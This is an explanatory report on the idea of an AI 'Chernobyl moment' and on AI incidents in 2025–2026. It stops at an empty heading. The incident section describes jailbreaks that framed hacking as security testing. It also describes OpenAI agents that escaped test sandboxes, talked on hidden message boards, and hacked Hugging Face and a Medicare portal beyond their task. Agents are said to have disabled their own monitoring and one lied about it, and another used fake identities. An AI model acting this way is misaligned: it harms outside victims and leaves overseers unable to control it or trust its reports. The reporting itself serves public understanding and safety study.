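The best-known early comparison between AI and nuclear technology concerned nuclear war. On 30 May 2023, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies would keep releasing a technology they feared so much. The linguist Emily Bender thought the "AI bros" were using fears of a monstrous AI to distract people from what they were already doing, such as taking data and wasting energy.

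The signatories used nuclear war as a measure of how much harm AI could do. A reactor accident is much smaller, and the industry that caused it has to answer to the public afterwards. CNAS (2023) mentioned Chernobyl in a Foreign Affairs article published the same day as the statement, but the article was about China. It warned that AI would not be the first case in which Beijing's haste had invited disaster. Two years later, the think tank used Chernobyl to make a point about American companies.

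### A disaster as a threat to American innovation

When CNAS published its Just Security article on 10 March 2025, the Trump administration wanted above all to win the AI race. In January, Trump had given his advisers until July to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". His administration was reportedly preparing to dismiss 500 employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre of expertise on frontier models.

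CNAS argued that these cuts would endanger the dominance Trump wanted. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported building more nuclear plants, but by 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. AI would start with less public support, because most Americans were already more concerned than excited about it. If hackers exploited flaws in AI-written software, or a terrorist used a model's advice to make a biological weapon, the public would turn on the technology and politicians would pass restrictive rules. American companies would slow down, and China could overtake the United States economically and militarily. Other countries might copy the European Union's heavier regulation or China's use of AI for surveillance.

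The article used "Chernobyl moment" to mean the reaction to a disaster, "a public backlash that could cripple AI development", but The Economist later used the phrase to mean the disaster itself.

CNAS wanted the government to keep its experts and have them test the most advanced models. It also proposed an agreed plan for what companies and agencies would each do in a crisis, and a central system for reporting AI incidents so that officials could write narrow rules based on actual failures. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) again called for preparation without onerous regulation. It added that companies' voluntary agreements to share information with the government would probably not be enough as companies came to have more to lose by being open.

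The Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but on a small budget. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) put the center's funding at roughly $10m a year, compared with about $88m for its British counterpart.

A reader can accept this case for safety without believing that AI could cause human extinction, or even caring much about safety for its own sake. That makes it useful in Washington, but it also limits what CNAS can recommend, because a rule strict enough to slow the leading companies substantially would cause some of the loss that CNAS wants to prevent.

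### Stuart Russell's unnamed executive

On a podcast in October 2025, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, told a story about the head of a big AI company. He has repeated it several times since, without ever naming the person.

The fullest version is in Whitworth's (2025) interview with Russell, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. The executive told Russell that the companies were in an arms race none of them could pull out of, and that only governments could stop it, by insisting on effective regulation. The executive "doesn't think that's going to happen unless there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster". Later in the interview, Russell says the same person thinks something like this is "the best we can hope for".

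Someone could predict that governments will not regulate AI without a disaster and still dread the disaster. To consider a disaster better than the likely alternative requires an additional belief, which Russell states when he says that without regulation the world is heading for "a much bigger disaster", the end of humanity.

In February 2026, Stuart Russell gave the Indian broadcaster NDTV only the more startling version. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that the executive described scenarios so grim that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be "the best case", because it would get governments to regulate. The article's opening paragraph presents the prediction as Russell's own opinion.

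On 17 June 2026 The Guardian published an article by Russell whose headline turned the prediction into a question. AInauten's summary, *Will it take a ‘Chernobyl-scale disaster’ for us to regulate AI?*, describes the article as a response to two events that month involving Anthropic: signs that the company's models were speeding up the research that produces their successors, and US government restrictions on access to new frontier models. Russell worried that later systems might carry out cyberattacks by themselves. He called for a licensing system that would require companies to meet minimum safety standards before they build and release frontier models, according to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026).

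Russell is the only source for the story, and no executive has publicly confirmed it. He also has an interest in it, since he campaigns for regulation and leads an international association for safe AI. The story is still plausible, because Anthropic described the same trap when it changed its safety policy in February. Russell has been more cautious when speaking about the executives as a group. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him telling the news agency AFP that each of the main companies' heads, "I believe, wants to disarm". He said none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief.

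Even if Russell's memory is exact, he is describing one executive's opinion. That executive could be one of the unnamed bosses in The Economist's report, so the two accounts may not be independent.

"Chernobyl-scale" also covers a wide range of disasters. Russell's examples to Whitworth were an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, cyberattacks that bring down communications worldwide, a war or civil conflict that begins when AI manipulates people's opinions, and a small engineered pandemic. People might cause these using AI as a tool, or AI systems might cause them as a warning to humans who try to shut them down. He put the toll at thousands or millions of deaths and the cost at several hundred billion dollars or more. Most of that range of deaths is well above the toll projected for the groups most exposed at Chernobyl.

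Russell also uses nuclear power as a standard for how much risk to accept. He reasons that if society tolerates one chance in ten million per year of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Both ends of his range imply that the actual risk is about one in a thousand per year. This is lower than some executives' estimates, although theirs cover catastrophes short of extinction. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10%, or one in 500 per year if spread evenly over 50 years.

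### Amodei and Wooldridge

Early in 2026, Dario Amodei and Michael Wooldridge warned of nearly opposite dangers. Amodei's January essay is about AI that works extremely well. He imagines 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, working together as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and thinks such AI could be only a year or two away. It might pursue its own goals. Terrorists could use it to kill on a huge scale, or a government or company could use it to seize power. Even peaceful use could cause mass unemployment, and such rapid change might destabilise society in unforeseen ways.

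His statement that the world was closer to real danger than in 2023 was partly a complaint about politics. He wrote that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that by 2026 politicians were mostly thinking about its opportunities, though the danger had grown. Yet he wanted only limited rules for the time being, reasoning that regulation can destroy economic value and often backfires, and that the people who doubt the risks might be right. He said that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". A disaster would provide such evidence, but so might a laboratory test or an accident that hurt nobody.

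Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, is more concerned about AI that fails. On 18 February 2026 he gave the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*, titled "This is not the AI we were promised", and The Guardian published his warning that the Hindenburg fire had "destroyed global interest in airships" and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". Futurism later quoted the passage. Wooldridge overstates the fire's effect on airships, because the industry was already in decline.

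RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) gives two of Wooldridge's examples, a lethal software update for self-driving cars and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. The underlying problem is that chatbots learn from probabilities. They can give accurate answers and then make something up, and they sound equally confident either way. Companies know this, but they are under intense commercial pressure to release products, so they may build the technology into cars or airlines before they have found out how it fails, and one update can reach a whole fleet. According to RNZ, Wooldridge predicts that such a disaster will happen, which goes further than calling it a real risk.

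The lecture itself seems to have been milder. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports that Wooldridge stressed it was not a critique of AI and called today's systems "quite marvellously weird". The college's account does not mention a disaster.

Amodei and Wooldridge have different worries, and the difference affects how to prevent a Chernobyl moment. More reliable models would ease Wooldridge's worry but could add to Amodei's if they were also more capable.

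### From Iran to Beijing

After The Economist's report in March, writers kept using the phrase in both senses. The use of AI in the wars in Iran and Ukraine prompted Open Forum's *Could Asimov’s laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026), published in May. It uses "Chernobyl moment" to mean a disaster that forces people to realise, too late, that they should have agreed on shared rules.

At the end of June, WIRED reported on a conference in China where researchers from both countries discussed the dangers of the AI race. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence organised it, and the participants included Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography, and Andrew Barto, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Cybersecurity was their greatest concern, according to *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a summary of WIRED's story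 on the Polish site Spider's Web. The headline means "They fear an AI disaster. They talk of a 'Chernobyl moment'".

Stephen Casper, an American at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who took part remotely, told WIRED that almost everyone in AI agreed that the field must not have its own Chernobyl moment. He did not specify what kind of event he meant, which probably makes agreement easier. A Chinese official worried about losing control of AI and an American investor worried about the value of AI shares can both endorse the statement.

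### What a warning shot is

Well before 2026, researchers who study extinction risks used the term "warning shot" for a harmful event, short of the worst case, that might move governments or companies to act on a larger danger. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term in AI safety to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano and gives Three Mile Island as an example from another field. It also notes that people disagree about how much harm the term requires. Some use it only for events with disastrous consequences, such as mass death, while others would include an AI system's attempt to break out of its safeguards that was caught before it did any damage.

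*Warning shot*, a reference entry on the EA Forum discussion site, uses the strict definition and suggests "warning sign" for anything else that raises concern, including a persuasive book. It reserves "fire alarm" for a sign so public that everyone knows everyone else has recognised the danger too. Many writers, however, use the three terms interchangeably. CNAS called an incident in July 2026 a warning shot after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked into another company. It was using the term in the looser sense, because the damage was limited.

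The Economist uses "Chernobyl moment" to mean an event of a certain size, whereas a warning shot depends on what people might learn from it. A deadly disaster that people blamed entirely on a foreign enemy would be a Chernobyl moment but a poor warning shot.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong forum post that supports halting the development of more capable AI, lists what a warning shot would need to lead to effective action. It would have to happen while there was still time to prevent something worse. It would also have to be sudden, shocking and surprising, because people would get used to gradual change. People would have to blame AI, whether or not it was responsible, and want less of it as a result. After a cyberattack, for instance, governments might instead buy more AI to defend their networks. Finally, someone would need to have a suitable policy ready.

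There may be little room between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one too strong to stop. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (Kokotajlo, 2020) started a discussion of this problem. One answer put the probability at about 5% that an AI would try to escape and take over despite having only a 1% chance of success, and would fail partway.

Fear of a catastrophe might not stop companies from releasing powerful AI systems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which treats "warning shot" and "Chernobyl moment" as the same thing, uses game theory to explain why. A company deciding whether to release such a system compares going first with letting a rival go first. A catastrophe would harm the company equally in either case. If it also considers both systems equally risky, the expected harm is the same for both options and doesn't affect its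 decision, however large that harm is.

Suppose the company puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% for its own system and 10% for its rival's. Going first then lowers the risk by five percentage points, and the worse a catastrophe looks, the more that reduction matters. A warning shot would therefore make the company hurry. In this model, a disaster slows the race only if it leads to measures that change what companies stand to gain or lose, such as legal liability or an obligation to share enormous profits.

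### The two opposed arguments

CNAS made the fullest case that a disaster would ruin AI's prospects, and Wooldridge and Casper share its concern about lasting distrust. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. A large AI disaster would turn the public against AI as a whole, including companies that had nothing to do with it.
2. Governments would respond to public anger with rules strict enough to stall the technology.
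3. A stall would cost society great benefits, and would cost the United States its lead over China.
4. Testing, incident reporting and government expertise can make a disaster less likely without slowing companies much.
5. Therefore anyone who wants AI to advance, including the industry, should support these precautions now.

The opposing argument comes from Russell's executive, and The Economist's leader put it more mildly when it hoped for something closer to Three Mile Island:

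1. Without binding rules, competing companies will build systems that could cause a catastrophe far worse than Chernobyl.
2. No company can stop by itself, because its rivals would overtake it.
3. Governments will not impose such rules on the strength of forecasts.
4. A limited disaster would make them act, effectively and in time.
5. Therefore a limited disaster may be the best outcome that anyone can realistically expect.

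*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that governments find it hard to justify acting on abstract technical risks that may never materialise. After an incident, campaigners can instead ask them to "respond to demonstrated failures", and pauses or compulsory oversight become easier to discuss.

Both arguments assume that a disaster would lead to much stricter rules. CNAS counts the public backlash as part of the damage, while the LessWrong post lists it among the conditions for an effective warning shot. CNAS treats the disaster itself as the catastrophe the country must avoid, whereas Russell's executive is comparing it with extinction.

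The executive's argument does not justify causing a disaster or neglecting precautions against one. Russell does not want to wait for a disaster. If governments adopted the licensing system he proposed in June, that would prove the executive's prediction wrong.

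## AI incidents from November 2025 to December 2026

Most people who warned of a Chernobyl moment were describing hypothetical disasters. Meanwhile, hackers used AI models to break into government and bank computers, and OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems without being told to. American forces, whose campaign in Iran relied partly on AI, killed more than 150 people in a strike that hit a school. Whether AI contributed to that strike is still disputed.

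### Two hacking operations that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers spied using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can write software, run it and react to the results. Anthropic detected the hackers in mid-September 2025 and made the case public in November. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data.

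Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). People mostly approved the major steps. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

*AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reported that the hackers got into only a few of the organisations. Anthropic did not name the victims, so the harm is hard to measure. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the organisations and informed the authorities. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic is the only source for that attribution and for the 80–90% estimate, and outsiders cannot easily check either because most of the evidence is in the company's own logs.

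The data theft from the Mexican government, which The Economist cited in March, began in December 2025. An unknown user told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker and claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. The user sent Claude more than 1,000 prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyse the stolen data, according to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*.

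The stolen data totaled about 150 gigabytes. Claims Journal (2026) lists documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, along with voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records cannot all belong to different living residents, although Security Affairs refers to 195 million "identities".

Accounts of the operation's extent differ. Security Affairs lists ten government agencies and a financial institution as targets, while Thomson Reuters lists the tax authority and at least eight other institutions. Claims Journal reports that the activity lasted about a month, but Thomson Reuters reports that it continued until mid-February. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, disclosed the theft on 25 February 2026. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

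A state-sponsored group could probably have run the Chinese campaign without Claude, though more slowly. If the Mexican hacker worked alone, as the researchers' description of a single user suggests, Claude did work that normally takes a team.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Published death tolls range from 108 to 180, mostly because they come from different stages of the count.

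According to the Associated Press's reconstruction of the day, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), doctors at the local hospital estimated by evening that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. Iranian state media put the toll at about 150 the next day and later at 168. A summary of the press article *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* gives a higher toll of 175 to 180.

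Airwars, a research group that documents civilian deaths in war, spent months identifying the victims. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that 157 people were identified by name, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults. Most of the adults worked at the school, and five were parents who each lost at least one child. Airwars estimates that 157 to 168 people were killed and another 95 to 111 were injured. This is the best available estimate because it is based on named victims, and the later Iranian figure is at the upper end of its range.

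President Trump at first questioned whether the United States was responsible and suggested that Iran was. An official told the AP, in a report carried by Iron Mountain Daily News (2026), that people in the military knew from the start that US forces had carried out strikes in the area but took time to verify that one had hit a school. On 11 March, The New York Times reported the preliminary finding of a military investigation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites the finding that the United States was responsible and had relied on outdated targeting data. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data. The agency's database still classified the building as a military facility because nobody had updated it when the building became a school.

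AI could have been involved through the Maven Smart System, targeting software made by Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that Maven lets military staff plan a strike in a single program, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets and help rank them. Language models such as Claude supply some of its information by scanning and summarising documents. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in November 2026 that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

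None of this shows that Maven or Claude selected the school. Semafor's sources blamed people. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. According to Futurism, the Times also reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but officials told the newspaper that the bombing was "human error" regardless of what the investigation found. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He argued that the strike would not have broken Anthropic's rules either way because "a human made that final call, not Claude", according to Amnesty International USA.

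AI could have contributed even if the mistake was human. Software that prepares targets in minutes can leave planners less time to check each one, so they may miss a mistake that was already in the database. Newsweek described press reports in which US officials blamed the outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and too much reliance on AI. To find out whether faster targeting led planners to miss a mistake at Minab, investigators would need to establish who reviewed the target, for how long, and with which tools.

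The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation. The public record therefore remains tentative, and the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly implicated" in the strike.

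### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided against a general release. It instead gave access, through Project Glasswing, to selected technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

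The restricted release of Mythos was a precaution rather than an incident, but it marked a change in what AI could do. In the Chinese campaign, the model made frequent mistakes, and people chose the targets and checked its results. By the following spring, Mythos's developer thought the model could find weaknesses faster than software companies could repair them without a head start.

Restricting a model's release does not stop other developers, who will build similar models and in some cases let anyone download them. It also does not prevent harm that a model can do before release, while its developer is still training or testing it. OpenAI had two serious cases of this in the summer of 2026, both involving agents it was using internally.

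### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI researchers had asked an agent to study public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

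The agent had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. The portal publishes statistics and does not hold sensitive information.

OpenAI's slowness angered the Australian government more than the damage did. The company's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but waited until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, to report it. It emailed the report to an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Because of further delays within the government, the prime minister's office and the country's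 AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived.

Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he called the situation "unacceptable", ordered an urgent review, and asked for advice on whether to refer it to the federal police. The government has also created a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It was already considering such a law, and the breach strengthened its case.

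Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

### The Hugging Face hack

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August.

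The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test because refusals would have obscured their hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer isolated from the internet. But the sandboxes could connect to an internal service for installing software packages, and this service could reach the internet.

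During training runs in May and June, agents had discovered that they could use the service to leave messages for one another and get online. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' heavy use of the service crashed it, and security staff rebuilt it and closed one of the routes the agents had used. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating, and they let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

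On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. Over the next two days the agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and gained control of many of its servers. They divided the work, with some looking for flaws and others for credentials. They took a limited amount of private data and gained access to the company's messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that agents had also used four accounts belonging to other people on four other online services.

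Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were probably going beyond what their task allowed, and continued anyway. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers, and another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

No human directed the hack, but OpenAI's choices made it more likely. ExploitGym contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the hack. The agents had no good way to give up on an impossible task, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Most of them already had the answer they needed, but they kept looking for the official solutions because they had read online that the test also checked how a solver had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised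 their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July. By the time OpenAI noticed, Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and the FBI had been told, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

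OpenAI responded strongly to the hack, even though it did little damage. The company locked away the model mainly responsible, a research prototype it had never planned to release, and increased its monitoring of agents. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour and publish their own report. According to an interview with Altman quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI stopped training its next major model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold. He said, "I think it is a good time to slow down." The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about the risks of such agents on 24 July. At the time, no one in the Australian government knew that another OpenAI agent had been inside a government portal for part of a night in June.

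Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, described AI agents that had carried out more than 17,000 actions that summer before Hugging Face contained them, in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She also cited an Anthropic agent that had tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. She wrote that these incidents were easy to dismiss because none had caused "consequential harm".

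### Do OpenAI's cases overlap?

The Medicare breach and the Hugging Face hack were separate events. The Medicare agent was researching health spending, while the agents behind the Hugging Face hack in July were taking a hacking test. The Medicare breach also came three weeks before the first use of Hugging Face's credentials. In both cases, though, OpenAI gave the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have and failed to notice at the time what they were doing.

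In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported a third episode, in which OpenAI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. According to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company grouped the episode with other early signs, before the Hugging Face hack, that agents were using the internet in unintended ways. Because the agents left messages in an outside system, much as the agents on the July message board did, the wiki posts are probably best understood as a precursor to the hack.

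OpenAI promised a clearer policy on disclosure. On 16 September it published six more cases and a new process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's public list of agent misbehaviour had grown to 19 cases by mid-October, most from May or June.

One of these cases closely resembles the Medicare breach. In June, an agent bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It was probably a different break-in, because the data are of a different kind and OpenAI added the case to its list in October, weeks after the Medicare breach became public. The website could be one of the other Australian systems that Hollingworth mentions, but OpenAI did not name it and did not immediately answer when Fortune asked.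 Until OpenAI identifies it, adding the 19 cases to the incidents that governments and researchers have announced could count some of them twice.

ABC News reported two newer cases on 20 October in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied doing so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

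### The South Korean banks

A hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacks affected at least five lenders and exposed customers' personal information, Lee reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

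The American security company CrowdStrike published its analysis on 7 October. The attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically searches networks for weaknesses, together with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu and from Elon Musk's xAI. The attacker ran these models in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so some headlines mentioned Anthropic. But Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so its use does not show that Claude helped with the hacking.

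CrowdStrike found personal details in the records of the attacker's AI tools that pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). CrowdStrike could not confirm that this person carried out the attacks, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026). The company thought the motive was money. Police were still trying to determine whether one person or an organised group was responsible.

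South Korea responded by planning to use more AI. Banks promised to spend more on AI-powered security, and regulators considered relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, because those rules also make it harder to use AI for defence. The head of CrowdStrike's Korean business said that AI had given the hacker the tools but weak security had let the hacker in, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). This explanation suits CrowdStrike, which sells security, but it could also apply to the Mexican theft, where the hacker also needed flaws to exploit.

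### The incidents against the definition

The first two questions in the table come from The Economist's definition. The last two come from Futurism's version, since a disaster could hardly taint the whole industry unless the public heard about it. AI counts as a cause if the harm would probably have been much smaller without it. An incident counts as highly visible if it was major news outside the technology and security press. The answer in the last column is yes only if the incident made people think worse of AI companies that had nothing to do with it.

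| Incident | Was AI a cause? | Was it deadly or ruinous? | Was it highly visible? | Did it damage the whole industry's standing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spying campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Yes, under human direction | No; a small number of organisations breached | Partly | No clear sign |
| Theft of Mexican records, disclosed February 2026 | Yes, under human direction | No; about 150 GB stolen | Partly | No clear sign |
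| Minab school strike, February 2026 | Disputed | Deadly; 157–168 people killed | Yes, worldwide | No clear sign; blame fell mainly on the US military |
| Medicare portal breach, June 2026 | Yes, without human direction | No; no known loss of personal data | Yes, in Australia | Possibly, in Australia |
| Hugging Face hack, July 2026 | Yes, without human direction | No; limited private data taken | Yes, internationally | Possibly, but mostly OpenAI's |
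| South Korean bank breaches, September–October 2026 | Probably, along with weak security | No; customers' data exposed | Yes, in South Korea | No clear sign; banks promised to buy more AI |

No incident gets a clear yes in all four columns. Minab comes closest to a Chernobyl moment, and on a literal reading of The Economist's word "implicated" it may already be one. The strike happened five days before The Economist published its briefing, which does not mention it. If AI had clearly caused the deaths, the case would satisfy the definition on any reading. But even when many people die, the public does not see an AI disaster if AI is one component of a system that people operate. After Minab, the military that fired on the school was the obvious party to blame, and most of the public argument was about old intelligence and the Pentagon's silence.

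The cause was much clearer in the two OpenAI break-ins, but almost nobody got hurt. The agents could still have done damage, because they had administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They used it to look for the answers to a test, but a criminal with the same access could have destroyed data or demanded a ransom. However, Hugging Face stopped the agents within days, with help from its own AI tools, even though the company that built the agents did not know what they were doing.

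People carried out the hacking operations against Mexico and the Chinese campaign's targets, and neither had a visible moment of disaster. Victims whose records were stolen in the Mexican hack may never learn whether a later fraud came from that theft. The public learned of both operations only weeks or months later, the first from a security start-up and the second from the maker of the model. *An AI disaster is getting ever closer* treated both as proof that the danger was no longer hypothetical, but ordinary people had little to picture. In South Korea, the victims were customers of well-known banks and the news came quickly, but banks and regulators mainly concluded that they needed better defences.

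Across these incidents, the evidence is weakest for damage to the whole industry. The July hack made international news, but the headlines were about OpenAI, as in Deutsche Welle's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Australia's planned law would also apply to other companies, which would burden them even if Australians think no worse of them. OpenAI did the most to present the problem as a general one. When it published its six cases in September, it said that the AI industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

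## Which disaster industry leaders expect

Since The Economist's report in March 2026, AI executives and researchers have become more specific about the disaster they fear. Most name either a pandemic that somebody starts with the help of AI or a cyberattack that cuts off basic services such as banking or electricity. They tend to describe the pandemic as the worst possibility and the cyberattack as the one likely to happen first.

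Altman warned in an early April interview with the news site Axios that AI was creating new risks in cybersecurity and biology, according to the South Korean technology site Digital Today. Gülen (2026) reported for Dataconomy that Altman thought a "world-shaking" cyberattack within twelve months was "totally possible", and that he wanted network defenders to do more to prevent one. The quote doesn't show how likely he thought an attack was, because even an event with a 2% chance of happening is possible.

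### A letter about synthetic DNA

On 4 June the heads of several rival AI companies signed a public letter asking Congress for protection against biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

The letter is about the sale of DNA. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a company online and receive the molecule by post. This has sped up vaccine development, but strands of DNA can also be used to rebuild viruses, by methods that scientists published more than twenty years ago. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published the full text. Under the rules described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), sellers of DNA and makers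 of the machines that produce it would have to check requests for dangerous sequences and confirm that the customer is legitimate. Sellers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a threat to its source. Many of the largest sellers already do this voluntarily.

The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They saw a "real possibility" that lack of knowledge would become less of a barrier to biological weapons. But they called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and said that support for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. This allowed people who disagree about AI in general to sign, including Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. The heads of companies that sell synthetic DNA also signed.

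The letter is good evidence that the executives consider biological weapons a serious enough threat to need a law. It doesn't show how likely they think an attack is, and the law they asked for would apply to DNA companies rather than to their own companies.

### What executives say in private

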